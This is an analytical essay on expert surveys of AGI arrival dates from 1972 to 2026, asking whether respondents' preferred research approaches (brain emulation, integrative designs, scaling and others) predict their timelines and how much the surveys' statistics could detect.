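# Which research approaches experts expect to lead to AGI, and whether those beliefs track their predicted dates

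## What the surveys ask and how it could bear on dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will exist. Since the early 1970s, several groups have polled experts on the date, and some have also asked what would bring AGI about. In a typical online survey of this kind, experts select possible contributors from a list, such as "cognitive science" or "faster computing hardware", and then give the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist.

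One would expect the approaches an expert selects in a survey to help predict the year they give for AGI. An expert who thinks progress depends on a better understanding of the mind is waiting for something different from an expert who is waiting for cheaper chips. Whether their dates differ is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how researchers ask the survey questions.

### How researchers elicit a date

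A forecast of when AGI will exist is called a timeline. Few researchers ask for a single year, because that would hide how unsure the respondent is. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked for the years by which a respondent saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AGI would exist, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Suppose somebody answers 2035, 2050 and 2100. The 65 years between the first and last dates show how uncertain this person is. Most of those years fall after 2050, so the person leaves more room for delay than for an early arrival.

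A researcher can also fix the years and ask for the probabilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did both in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. They split the sample because the wording of a question can shift the answer, and they do not know which wording gives more accurate dates. Anyone comparing two groups' dates therefore has to check that both groups answered the same form of the question.

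The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the question about AGI had two parts. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. Such a conditional date is earlier than an unconditional one because it leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive. For example, someone who gives AGI a 60% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, an even chance by 2050 gives it only a 30% chance by 2050 overall. Because the question is about the panel's agreement, a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to agree may also name a later year than the one in which they themselves think AGI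 will exist.

Papers usually summarize the answers with a median, the date with half of the respondents on either side. The mean is misleading here because respondents can't name a past year but can name a very distant one, up to 5000 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. If five respondents answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 5000, their median is 2045, but their mean is 2636, more than 500 years from any of their answers.

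Answers of "never" are even harder to average. Müller and Bostrom provided a separate box for them and left them out of the averages, which makes the group look somewhat more confident of an early date than it is. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, with the probability of arrival rising over time, and then averaged the curves. In an average of a thousand curves, one person can change the probability for any year by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

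### What counts as arrival

The predicted date also depends on what kind of machine the respondent has in mind. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI because it might have associated their questionnaire with one group of researchers. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and conceded that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant. Grace and colleagues define HLMI more strictly, as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption.

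The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses AGI more loosely, as shorthand for systems that could automate most cognitive labour. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is too strict in one way and too lenient in another, because it includes robotics, which lags behind, but omits the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights.

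Even specialists mix up these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording to the survey by Grace and colleagues.

Definitions also affect answers about which research approaches will lead to AGI. A respondent who has "every task" in mind, including wiring a house, has good reason to consider robotics important. The same person might leave out robotics under the Forecasting Research Institute's non-physical definition, even with the same opinions about AI.

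### Approaches, inputs and enablers

An approach is a research programme or method that might produce AGI, such as neural networks. An input is a resource that progress draws on under any approach, such as computing power, data, money or researchers' effort. Müller and Bostrom asked which "research approaches" might contribute the most to HLMI, but their list of 17 options mixes approaches, such as "logic-based systems" and "swarm intelligence", with inputs, such as "faster computing hardware" and "large-scale datasets". It also includes options for a method currently unknown and for no method at all. They called the list eclectic and gave little weight to the particular options. The mixture makes the answers harder to interpret, because anyone who builds neural networks needs hardware, so a person who chose "faster computing hardware" and a person who chose neural networks may hold the same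 view.

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate question about the inputs to AI progress. Respondents were asked to imagine that only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much AI progress would have slowed. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. The question is about the past, and someone may think that cheap computing drove the last decade's progress but will not lead to AGI.

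A third kind of question is whether today's methods will reach AGI if developers supply more of the same inputs, or whether the field must find something new. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They distinguish people who doubt that models will keep improving as developers enlarge them from people who accept that they will but doubt that the resulting abilities amount to general intelligence.

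An enabler is any approach, input or event that a respondent says would help bring about AGI, and a blocker is one that they say would hinder it. The category is deliberately wide, so a new learning method, a larger supply of electricity and a change in the law could all be enablers. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Because the question specifies a year, the answers almost certainly depend on each panelist's timeline. For example, a panelist who thinks AGI is impossible before 2070 has every reason to see strong blockers to AGI by 2040.

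### The main approaches

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. A training procedure adjusts these connections until the network's outputs fit many examples, so programmers do not write the rules it follows. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, a design known as deep learning.

Logic-based systems store knowledge as explicit statements and derive new statements using rules of inference. A person can check each step, but somebody has to supply the statements or find a way for the machine to acquire them.

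Integrative designs combine several methods in one architecture, for instance a neural network for vision, a logical reasoner for planning, and a separate memory. Müller and Bostrom list them as "integrated cognitive architectures". Supporters of these designs doubt that any one method can cover everything a mind does.

Supporters of embodied systems hold that intelligence develops through acting in the physical world with a body and senses, so a program trained only on text would lack something essential. Müller and Bostrom list robotics separately, which is reasonable because a factory robot can repeat a fixed routine without learning from its surroundings.

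Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure in enough detail that software reproduces its function. In principle this needs no theory of intelligence, but it does need scanning technology that nobody yet has for a human brain. Cognitive science and computational neuroscience, which are also on the list, study the mind and the brain for principles that engineers could reuse without copying anyone's brain.

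Scaling means improving AI by using existing methods with more computing power, more data and larger models. The term covers both an approach and its inputs, because in practice the models being scaled are neural networks. The case for scaling rests largely on scaling laws, regularities in which each doubling of an input improves a model's measured performance by a consistent fraction. Sarma and colleagues point out that the link between such measurements and general intelligence is unclear.

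### What each answer format can record

When respondents must pick one option, their answers show which one they put first, but not whether they believe AGI needs two things together or consider the runner-up nearly as important.

Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick as many options as they liked. A tick counts the same whether the respondent thinks an approach is decisive or mildly useful, and an empty box may mean rejection or indifference. For dates, the most serious problem is that the same two ticks can imply different years. They may mean that AGI needs both approaches and has to wait for the slower one, or that either would be enough and AGI arrives with the faster one.

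A ranking shows the order of the options but not how far apart they are. A respondent may consider the fifth item almost as important as the first, or useless. Rating each item separately, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", avoids this problem, though two people with the same view may choose different ratings.

Asking for probabilities can capture the most information. If the options exclude one another and cover every case, the probabilities must add up to 100%. Müller and Bostrom enforced this in a question on the long-run effects of HLMI, with a running total that stayed red until it reached 100%. Enablers do not exclude one another, so their probabilities can add up to far more than 100%. The drawback is that estimating probabilities takes effort, and a respondent who has never thought about an approach in numerical terms may type a round number.

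### The expected link, and how to test it

In general, someone who thinks that AGI needs a missing discovery should expect a later date. Suppose Anna thinks that scaling up present methods will produce AGI, while Ben thinks that it also needs a discovery nobody has made, and they agree about everything else. Ben has to wait for everything Anna is waiting for, and for the discovery too, so his date should be no earlier than hers and will usually be later.

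Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion along roughly this line. Their "scaling maximalists" expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Their "paradigm shift advocates" expect it in the 2030s and 2040s if targeted improvements to deep learning are enough, and in the 2050s or later if the field needs a more radical change. These groups are ideal types, and Sarma and colleagues did not derive them from a poll that matched each person's view of the route with that person's date. The ranges also overlap in the early 2030s, so even if views on the route tracked dates exactly as described, some experts who think a discovery is missing could give dates as early as some who favor scaling.

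Müller and Bostrom wanted to see, more narrowly, whether people who thought embodied systems crucial would expect a longer wait for HLMI. That is plausible, if only because physical machines take time to build and test. They also put the list of approaches before the question about years, so that respondents would think about what HLMI involves before estimating when it would arrive. If that order had any effect, it probably made the two answers more consistent.

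It is harder to say whether other options should go with earlier or later dates. A respondent who ticks faster hardware could give an early date because chips improve steadily, or a late one because they think present chips are far too slow. The link between route and date holds only if other things are equal, and a simple probability model shows how a respondent's other beliefs can cancel it.

Researchers look for such links by measuring correlation, which is how closely two answers move together on a scale from −1 to 1. A value near zero means that knowing one answer is little help in guessing the other. In a hypothetical survey, 40 of 100 respondents tick "embodied systems", and their median 50% date is 2060, against 2045 for the other 60. The correlation would normally be positive, because ticking the box goes with later dates. But it may be weak if the dates within each group are spread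 over a century, since knowing whether someone ticked the box would then be little help in guessing their date.

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large. One way to check is to reassign the 40 ticks at random among the same 100 people, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of these reassignments that give a gap of 15 years or more. By convention, researchers call the original gap significant if the p-value is below one in 20. For some comparisons, Grace and colleagues use Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages, a sensible precaution when a few respondents name years centuries away.

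With thousands of respondents, a gap of only a year or two between predicted dates can be statistically significant. A small survey can miss a gap of ten years, especially if few respondents chose the option being tested, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there is none. Seventeen options and three dates also allow 51 comparisons, of which two or three would pass the one-in-20 threshold by chance alone.

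## Early conference polls, 1972 to 2011

In 1972 Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on the date of human-level AI from the following three decades. Michie also asked about brain research, so this first poll covered beliefs about the route to human-level AI as well as its date.

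### Brain research in the polls of 1972 and 2006

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traced the questionnaire through archives and found that Michie first gave it to a small group of researchers who met on Lake Como in June 1972, with one copy for the first day and another for the last. He later gave it to the 67 computer scientists.

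Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, plotted four of the results as curves on one graph. Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for machines to show intelligence at adult human level, for the field to yield significant industrial spin-off, for it to contribute to brain studies, and for brain studies to contribute to it. The last estimate bears on the research approach, but it covers only when brain studies would help, not how much. A respondent who answered "ten years" may have expected a decisive discovery or a useful hint.

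Michie's respondents did not expect human-level intelligence especially soon. Müller and Bostrom reprint the five points on his curve as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. On that reading, 40% of respondents expected it to take more than 50 years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace gets the same median from a count of 63 respondents, and notes that with only five options, some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

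Michie could have checked whether the people who expected early help from brain research also expected early human-level machines. But he published only the totals for each question, so readers can't match each person's answers to the two questions.

Michie's own view of the route did not give him a date. He thought the field should build what he called an integrated cognitive system, a single program able to represent its surroundings, plan, look for missing information, recover from errors and learn from its record. He wrote that each of these abilities already existed in some experimental system, and that a complete but primitive working model seemed not very far off. He considered inductive generalization the most interesting of the abilities and the one researchers understood least. He treated the time it would then take to reach near-human performance as a separate topic, and saw no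 objective basis for estimating it.

Another poll with questions about the brain took place in July 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years since the summer workshop there that many regard as the start of AI research. According to Müller and Bostrom, participants voted with wireless devices on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organizers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three votes from the first day. One was about when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The other two were about when we would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, with one vote on its basic operations, meaning its mental steps, and the other on its architecture, meaning how it organizes control.

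| AI@50 question | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) | 123 |
| We understand the brain's operations well enough | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) | 89 |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) | 110 |

Forty-one percent of voters said that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence, but far fewer said that we would never understand the brain well enough. The differences between the three rows suggest that many participants expected neuroscience to succeed but full machine intelligence never to be achieved. If they had considered knowledge of the brain the only thing missing, the rows should look similar.

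This comparison needs care because the number of votes differs by question. Fifty people answered "never" to full simulation. On the brain's architecture, 13 fewer people voted and 15 answered "never". If everyone who voted on architecture had also voted on simulation, at most 28 of the 50 could have skipped the architecture question or answered it with "never", so at least 22 expected us to understand the architecture one day. The same calculation gives no minimum for the question on mental steps, because 34 people dropped out and 19 said "never", a total of 53. The missing votes alone could account for the drop in "never" answers from 50 to 19.

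The wording may also explain part of it. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" covers more than "human thought", and a voter could accept that machines will think while denying that they will feel. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some participants took the question to be partly about machine consciousness. If he is right, some of the 50 "never" votes had little to do with machines' abilities, and it would be wrong to count them as very late forecasts for AGI. Muehlhauser also thought that many of the voters were probably students.

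### Approaches and funding at AGI-09

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who work directly on general intelligence, and offered them a choice between research approaches. Neither Michie's graph nor the three published votes from AI@50 involve such a choice. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven of the participants came from academia, including six PhD students, and that most of the others worked in companies or independent research organizations. All but four were actively doing AI research.

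The questionnaire included eight options for the software behind the first AGI:

- formal neural networks
- probability theory, in which a program reasons by adjusting degrees of belief
- uncertain logic, which attaches degrees of certainty to statements and the inferences drawn from them
- evolutionary learning, which generates many variants of a solution and keeps the best
- a large knowledge base written by hand
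- mathematical theory
- nonlinear dynamical systems, whose state changes over time in ways that are not proportional to their inputs
- an integrative design that combines several of these paradigms

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that a strong majority of the experts considered integrative designs more likely than any narrow technique to contribute critically to human-level AGI. Goertzel and colleagues report that probability theory had the most support among the single techniques, but that none, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few experts. Their magazine summary gives no counts for the individual options.

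It is hard to know how strongly the respondents who chose integrative designs believed in them. An integrative design can contain every other item on the list, so a researcher with a detailed plan for combining logic with learning could choose it, and so could one who had no idea which technique would matter. These two could easily predict different dates for AGI, since the first may think the parts exist and only need assembling, while the second may think nobody yet knows what the parts are.

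Robotics was the only approach that participants linked to a timeframe. A few were highly confident that it was the correct path to AGI in the relatively near term, while the rest thought that AGI probably did not need it. This runs against the expectation, which Müller and Bostrom later set out to test, that people who consider a body essential will predict a longer wait. But a few enthusiasts among 21 people are weak evidence, and they may have been optimistic about AI in general before they settled on robotics.

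The group expected AGI fairly soon. The median participant gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to seem human) by 2020, 50% by 2040, and 90% by 2075. The median 50% date was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. AI Impacts warns that attendees of such a conference are probably far more optimistic about dates than most of their colleagues. If nearly everyone in a sample is an optimist who favors integrative designs, we can learn very little from it about whether optimism and favoring those designs are related.

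Participants disagreed about the order of these milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. One expert argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that took the test would have to hide its superiority. Another thought that progress in language processing might let an AI pass the school exam without being as intelligent as a nine-year-old. Goertzel and colleagues conclude that the order may depend on how AI develops. If so, experts' views about the route to AGI could lead them to predict an earlier date for one milestone and a later date for another, and a survey that asked about only one milestone would miss the effect on the other.

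The questionnaire also asked participants for their dates twice, once under existing funding and once assuming that $100 billion a year would go into AGI research. This is a better way to study what drives a forecast than comparing different people, because each participant's other beliefs stay the same. AI Impacts reports that the dates moved by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some participants saw $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the effect of the larger sum may have been somewhat greater than it appears.

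Many participants explained the small shift by saying that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that more money would not produce those breakthroughs. One said that progress depended on tools developed from earlier tools, and that these would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Others expected more funding to do harm, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration, and a rich field would suppress dissent. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had followed a single paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, and favoured modest grants for many groups with different approaches. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, likewise found that experts were most skeptical of massive funding when it would go to relatively few approaches.

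Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts were very likely sincere, since the same researchers would have gained the most from extra money. That is a fair point, but people in a small specialty might also expect a $100 billion programme to favor somebody else's approach, and many did fear that the money would be poorly targeted. Either way, we learn more about these timelines from the answers on funding than from the participants' choice of paradigm. Most participants seem to have thought that the date of AGI depended on ideas, which would arrive at about the same pace regardless of spending.

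### How brain-like the first AGI would be

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on machine intelligence and polled attendees. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Two respondents implied it would never happen.

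Respondents were asked to circle one of three descriptions of the first such machine. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected it to be extremely close to biology, meaning whole brain emulation. Another 12 expected it to be substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected it to be completely artificial, resembling a brain only as much as a plane resembles a bird.

Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this result from an even split, which would put 10.67 of the 32 answers in each category. The usual test, chi-squared, takes the difference between the actual and expected number in each category, squares it, divides by the expected number, and adds the results. Emulation contributes 2.67² / 10.67, or about 0.67, and the other two categories contribute 1.33² / 10.67, or about 0.17 each, for a sum of 1.0. The test has two degrees of freedom, because any two of the counts determine the third.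 Chance alone would therefore give a sum of 1.0 or more about 61% of the time.

With so few answers, the test could have missed a large difference between the options, so its result does not show that opinion at the conference was evenly divided. The sum has to reach 5.99 to be significant at the one-in-20 level. A split of 5, 11 and 16 would fall just short, at 5.69, even though one option would be three times as popular as another.

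These answers don't necessarily conflict with the AGI-09 group's broad agreement on integrative designs, because an integrative design could draw heavily on biology or not at all. The Oxford group gave later dates, especially at the upper end, where its median 90% date was 2150, against 2075 for the Turing test at AGI-09. This gap can't be attributed to views on the research approach, because the Oxford group was also forecasting a more demanding kind of machine and included people who had not chosen to work on AGI.

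The Oxford form linked route to date most directly in an open-ended question, which let respondents name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulating or uploading a brain, usually that of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. Others named an AI that could do AI research at a human level, or agreement that scientists understood the core algorithms of the human brain. One respondent listed large-scale quantum computing, far cheaper conventional computing and toddler-level intelligence.

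These answers show how a person gets from an approach to a year. Someone who named a monkey emulation has to estimate when it will happen and then add at most five years. But respondents were not asked when they expected the milestone, and two people who both named a monkey emulation could have placed it decades apart.

### What the Oxford correlations can rule out

Unlike the earlier pollsters, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the correlations between pairs of answers. They state that their data had 17 variables and 120 correlations, of which about six would pass the one-in-20 significance threshold by chance.

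To correct for this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Each p-value then has to be below 0.05 / 120, or roughly 0.0004, instead of 0.05. This limits the risk that even one accidental correlation in the whole set passes to at most one in 20, but many real, moderate correlations fail too.

Three correlations remained, none of them between the type of AI and a predicted date. People who gave later years for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence also tended to give a higher probability to neutral consequences (a correlation of 0.8). Those who thought an open-source project more likely to develop it first tended to give a higher probability to an extremely good outcome (0.64), and those who thought some "other" kind of developer more likely tended to give a higher probability to a neutral one (0.66).

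Even the strongest of these correlations may come mostly from a few late answers. The sample was small, and while half of the 10% dates lay between 2020 and 2030, the latest was 2080. Sandberg and Bostrom also don't explain how they handled answers of "never", which can't be placed on a scale of years.

With about 32 answers, only correlations above roughly 0.59 would pass the corrected threshold, so the missing fourth correlation is weak evidence that beliefs about the route do not affect dates. A correlation of 0.59 is very strong for opinions of this kind. It would mean that the type of AI a respondent expected accounted for about 35% of the variation in dates. If the true correlation among such experts were 0.5, which would still be a striking finding, a sample of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

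Without the correction, the threshold would have been about 0.35. Sandberg and Bostrom say that some correlations were individually significant, but not which ones. The correlation between the type of AI and the predicted date could be one of them.

It is also unclear whether Sandberg and Bostrom tested this pair. Seventeen variables form 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs, while 16 variables form 120. They do not list the variables, but the form yields 17 if one counts the three dates, the six types of developer, the five kinds of outcome, the resemblance to the brain, the respondent's prior interest, and a forecast of whether IBM's Watson computer would win a television quiz. If they calculated 120 correlations, they left out one of these, plausibly the resemblance to the brain, because it is a choice between descriptions rather than a quantity. If they calculated 136, the corrected threshold barely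 changes.

Sandberg and Bostrom also compared respondents by field, using four groups: philosophy, AI and robotics, general computer science, and other academics and business. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. The groups did not differ significantly in the type of AI they expected, who they thought would develop it, or the consequences they foresaw. Merging them into two larger groups did not change this. Sandberg and Bostrom do not list a comparison of predicted dates. Only six respondents were philosophers and eight worked in AI and robotics, so the analysis could have detected only a large difference between these fields.

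Sandberg and Bostrom call their survey an informal poll of a self-selected group, and note that some people had come in groups and presumably held similar views. Such similarity would further reduce the independent information in the sample. Small samples like this one were among the reasons Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012–13.

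## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012–13

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 answers, nearly five times as many as the Oxford poll of 2011. They wanted to know, among other things, whether experts' preferred approaches to HLMI were linked to the dates they predicted. They found no such link, but they report this in a single sentence without figures. Calculations from the numbers they did publish show that the survey could have missed a link that shifted predicted dates by several decades.

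### The four groups

PT-AI consists of people who attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organized in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most are theorists who do no technical work, and many are critical of claims that AI will progress easily. The AGI group attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. The great majority do technical work, and they think the field should return to pursuing general intelligence directly. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 consists of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to the database Microsoft Academic Search. They work mostly on technical AI and are older than the average academic, and many are based in the United States.

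| Group | Invited | Answers | Response rate | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the answers, so it weighs heavily in every combined figure. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences from which the PT-AI and AGI groups were drawn, and they assume that most people in the other two groups had never heard of either of them. A few people belonged to more than one group. Each received one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in every group they belonged to, so somewhat fewer than 170 individuals responded.

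### What respondents ticked

The questionnaire began by defining HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then selected "the research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" by ticking any number of 17 boxes. The last column of the table converts each percentage into a number of people, assuming that 169 of the 170 respondents answered this question, the total that fits the percentages.

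| Option | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 |
| Other method(s) currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 55 |
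| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 |
| Other method(s) currently known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | 40 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 |
| No method will ever contribute to this aim | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | no whole number fits |

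The survey's options included algorithmic complexity theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. They also included swarm intelligence, the problem-solving that can emerge when many simple agents follow local rules, as ants do, and Bayesian nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

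No option won a majority. Cognitive science came first. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which today's leading systems rely on, came fourth, fifth and sixth. Only seven people ticked robotics, which is surprising because many professions involve manual work. Respondents may have thought that "embodied systems" covered robotics, or they may have had office work in mind.

The percentages add up to 473.5%, so the average respondent ticked about 4.7 options. This makes it hard to divide respondents into groups by the approach they favour. Someone who ticked whole brain emulation probably ticked three or four other options too, and people who didn't tick it may have made most of the same other choices.

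Müller and Bostrom's remark that the particular options matter little is reasonable if the list serves only to make respondents think. It is less reasonable if the list is also supposed to show whether believers in one approach predict later dates, because then the options must capture what people believe. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, published on the conference's website, several respondents complained that the options didn't. One wanted a box for machine learning in general in place of neural networks. Another believed in an overlay of logic, swarms and evolution, but did not regard this as an "integrated cognitive architecture" and so left that box empty. David Weinbaum said the list lacked an approach based on complex adaptive systems.

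Some respondents also questioned the definition of HLMI. One asked whether a system built for a single profession would count. If so, this respondent was unsure that HLMI still lay in the future, because the answer depended on how finely one divides human work into professions. Another thought that a bundle of narrow programs might satisfy the definition without being generally intelligent. People who read HLMI this way have less reason to think it requires a theory of the mind, whichever research approaches they select in the survey.

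### Asking about approaches first

Müller and Bostrom hoped that people who saw the list first would give better dates. Nobody can tell whether this worked, because all four groups saw the list first. The questions were also on a single web page with one button at the end, so respondents could read the question about years before ticking anything, or change their ticks afterwards.

The Oxford poll of 2011 did ask for dates first, and its median 50% date was 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's. But the two polls defined the machine differently and reached different people, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of question order. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning people in one sample to different question orders. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of researchers reports that seemingly unimportant framing choices have affected answers.

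Müller and Bostrom kept the questionnaire to four main questions with simple choices so that more people would respond, but this worked against their other aim of prompting reflection. A few minutes of ticking boxes may not produce much thought. The computer scientist Richard Sutton commented, "The questions invite us not to think carefully," though his specific complaints were about how the questionnaire treated human performance and the impact of HLMI, not the list of approaches. If the order of the questions did make people's predicted dates and chosen approaches more consistent, the absence of a correlation is slightly stronger evidence that the two are unrelated.

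### The emulation split

Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups' choices of approach except on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group ticked and nobody in TOP100 did. If the 33 people who ticked it had been distributed at random among the two groups' 101 members, the probability that all of them would be in the AGI group is roughly one in a million. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, even after any reasonable correction for the number of options and groups.

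The lack of other differences is much weaker evidence. With 72 people in one group and 29 in the other, if around 40% of people choose an option, the groups' shares have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the difference to be significant. For example, 48% of the AGI group and 28% of the other group could have chosen neural networks without the difference being significant. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a popular discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, nevertheless describes the groups' responses as "very similar". It also presents the survey as showing which routes people think most likely, but a respondent may well think that cognitive science will contribute a great deal to HLMI and still expect a different route to produce the first such machine.

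The AGI group, which supported emulation the most, also gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2040, compared with 2050 for TOP100. This gap is missing from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, whose table lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for TOP100. Those are the figures for all respondents combined, apparently entered in the wrong row. The two groups differed even more about what comes after HLMI. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% for TOP100.

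The differences among the four groups are not enough to show that people who expect emulation to lead to AGI also predict earlier dates. The groups differ in many other ways, and four are too few to separate the possible causes. Testing for a link requires comparing individual respondents.

### How large a link the survey could have missed

Müller and Bostrom compared individual respondents' answers and report finding no "relevant correlations" between the approaches they ticked and their predictions. They don't say how they defined "relevant", which measure of correlation they used, or how they treated people who answered "never".

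Emulation is a convenient example for seeing what such a comparison could detect, because 49 people ticked it and 120 did not. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, was 153 years for the 50% date. If the two sets of people really had the same mean date, chance alone would still produce a gap between them in any one survey, and the typical size of that gap is

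153 × √(1/49 + 1/120) ≈ 26 years.

A gap has to be about 51 years, roughly twice this size, to be significant at the one-in-20 level. If believers in emulation had given dates for HLMI that averaged 40 years earlier than everyone else's, a comparison of means would not have found a significant difference. Even with a true gap of 51 years, the survey would have had only an even chance of detecting it. A four-in-five chance would require a gap of about 73 years.

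The figures for the other main options are similar. Respondents who chose embodied systems, the group Müller and Bostrom had particularly in mind, would have needed a mean date about 48 years later than other respondents for the difference to be detectable. For the 55 people who chose a method that is still completely unknown, the threshold is 49 years. They have the clearest reason to expect late dates, since they may be waiting for a discovery, but a resulting delay of 20 or 30 years would have been too small to detect. For robotics, which had seven supporters, the threshold is well over a century.

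The survey looks more sensitive than this when measured in correlations. With 169 answers, even a correlation of 0.15, which most researchers would call weak, is significant. It corresponds to a gap of half a century only because a few very late answers widen the spread of predicted dates. If Müller and Bostrom counted only correlations of at least 0.3 as relevant, they could have disregarded a gap of 100 years.

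The standard deviation is so large because it depends on squared distances from the mean of 2081. One respondent who answered 3000 would account for more than a fifth of all the variation in the 50% dates. Whether that person ticked emulation could then matter more than the opinions of dozens of others.

The AGI group and TOP100 have median 50% dates ten years apart, but their mean 50% dates are 2073 and 2072, so someone who looked only at the means would conclude that the two groups agreed.

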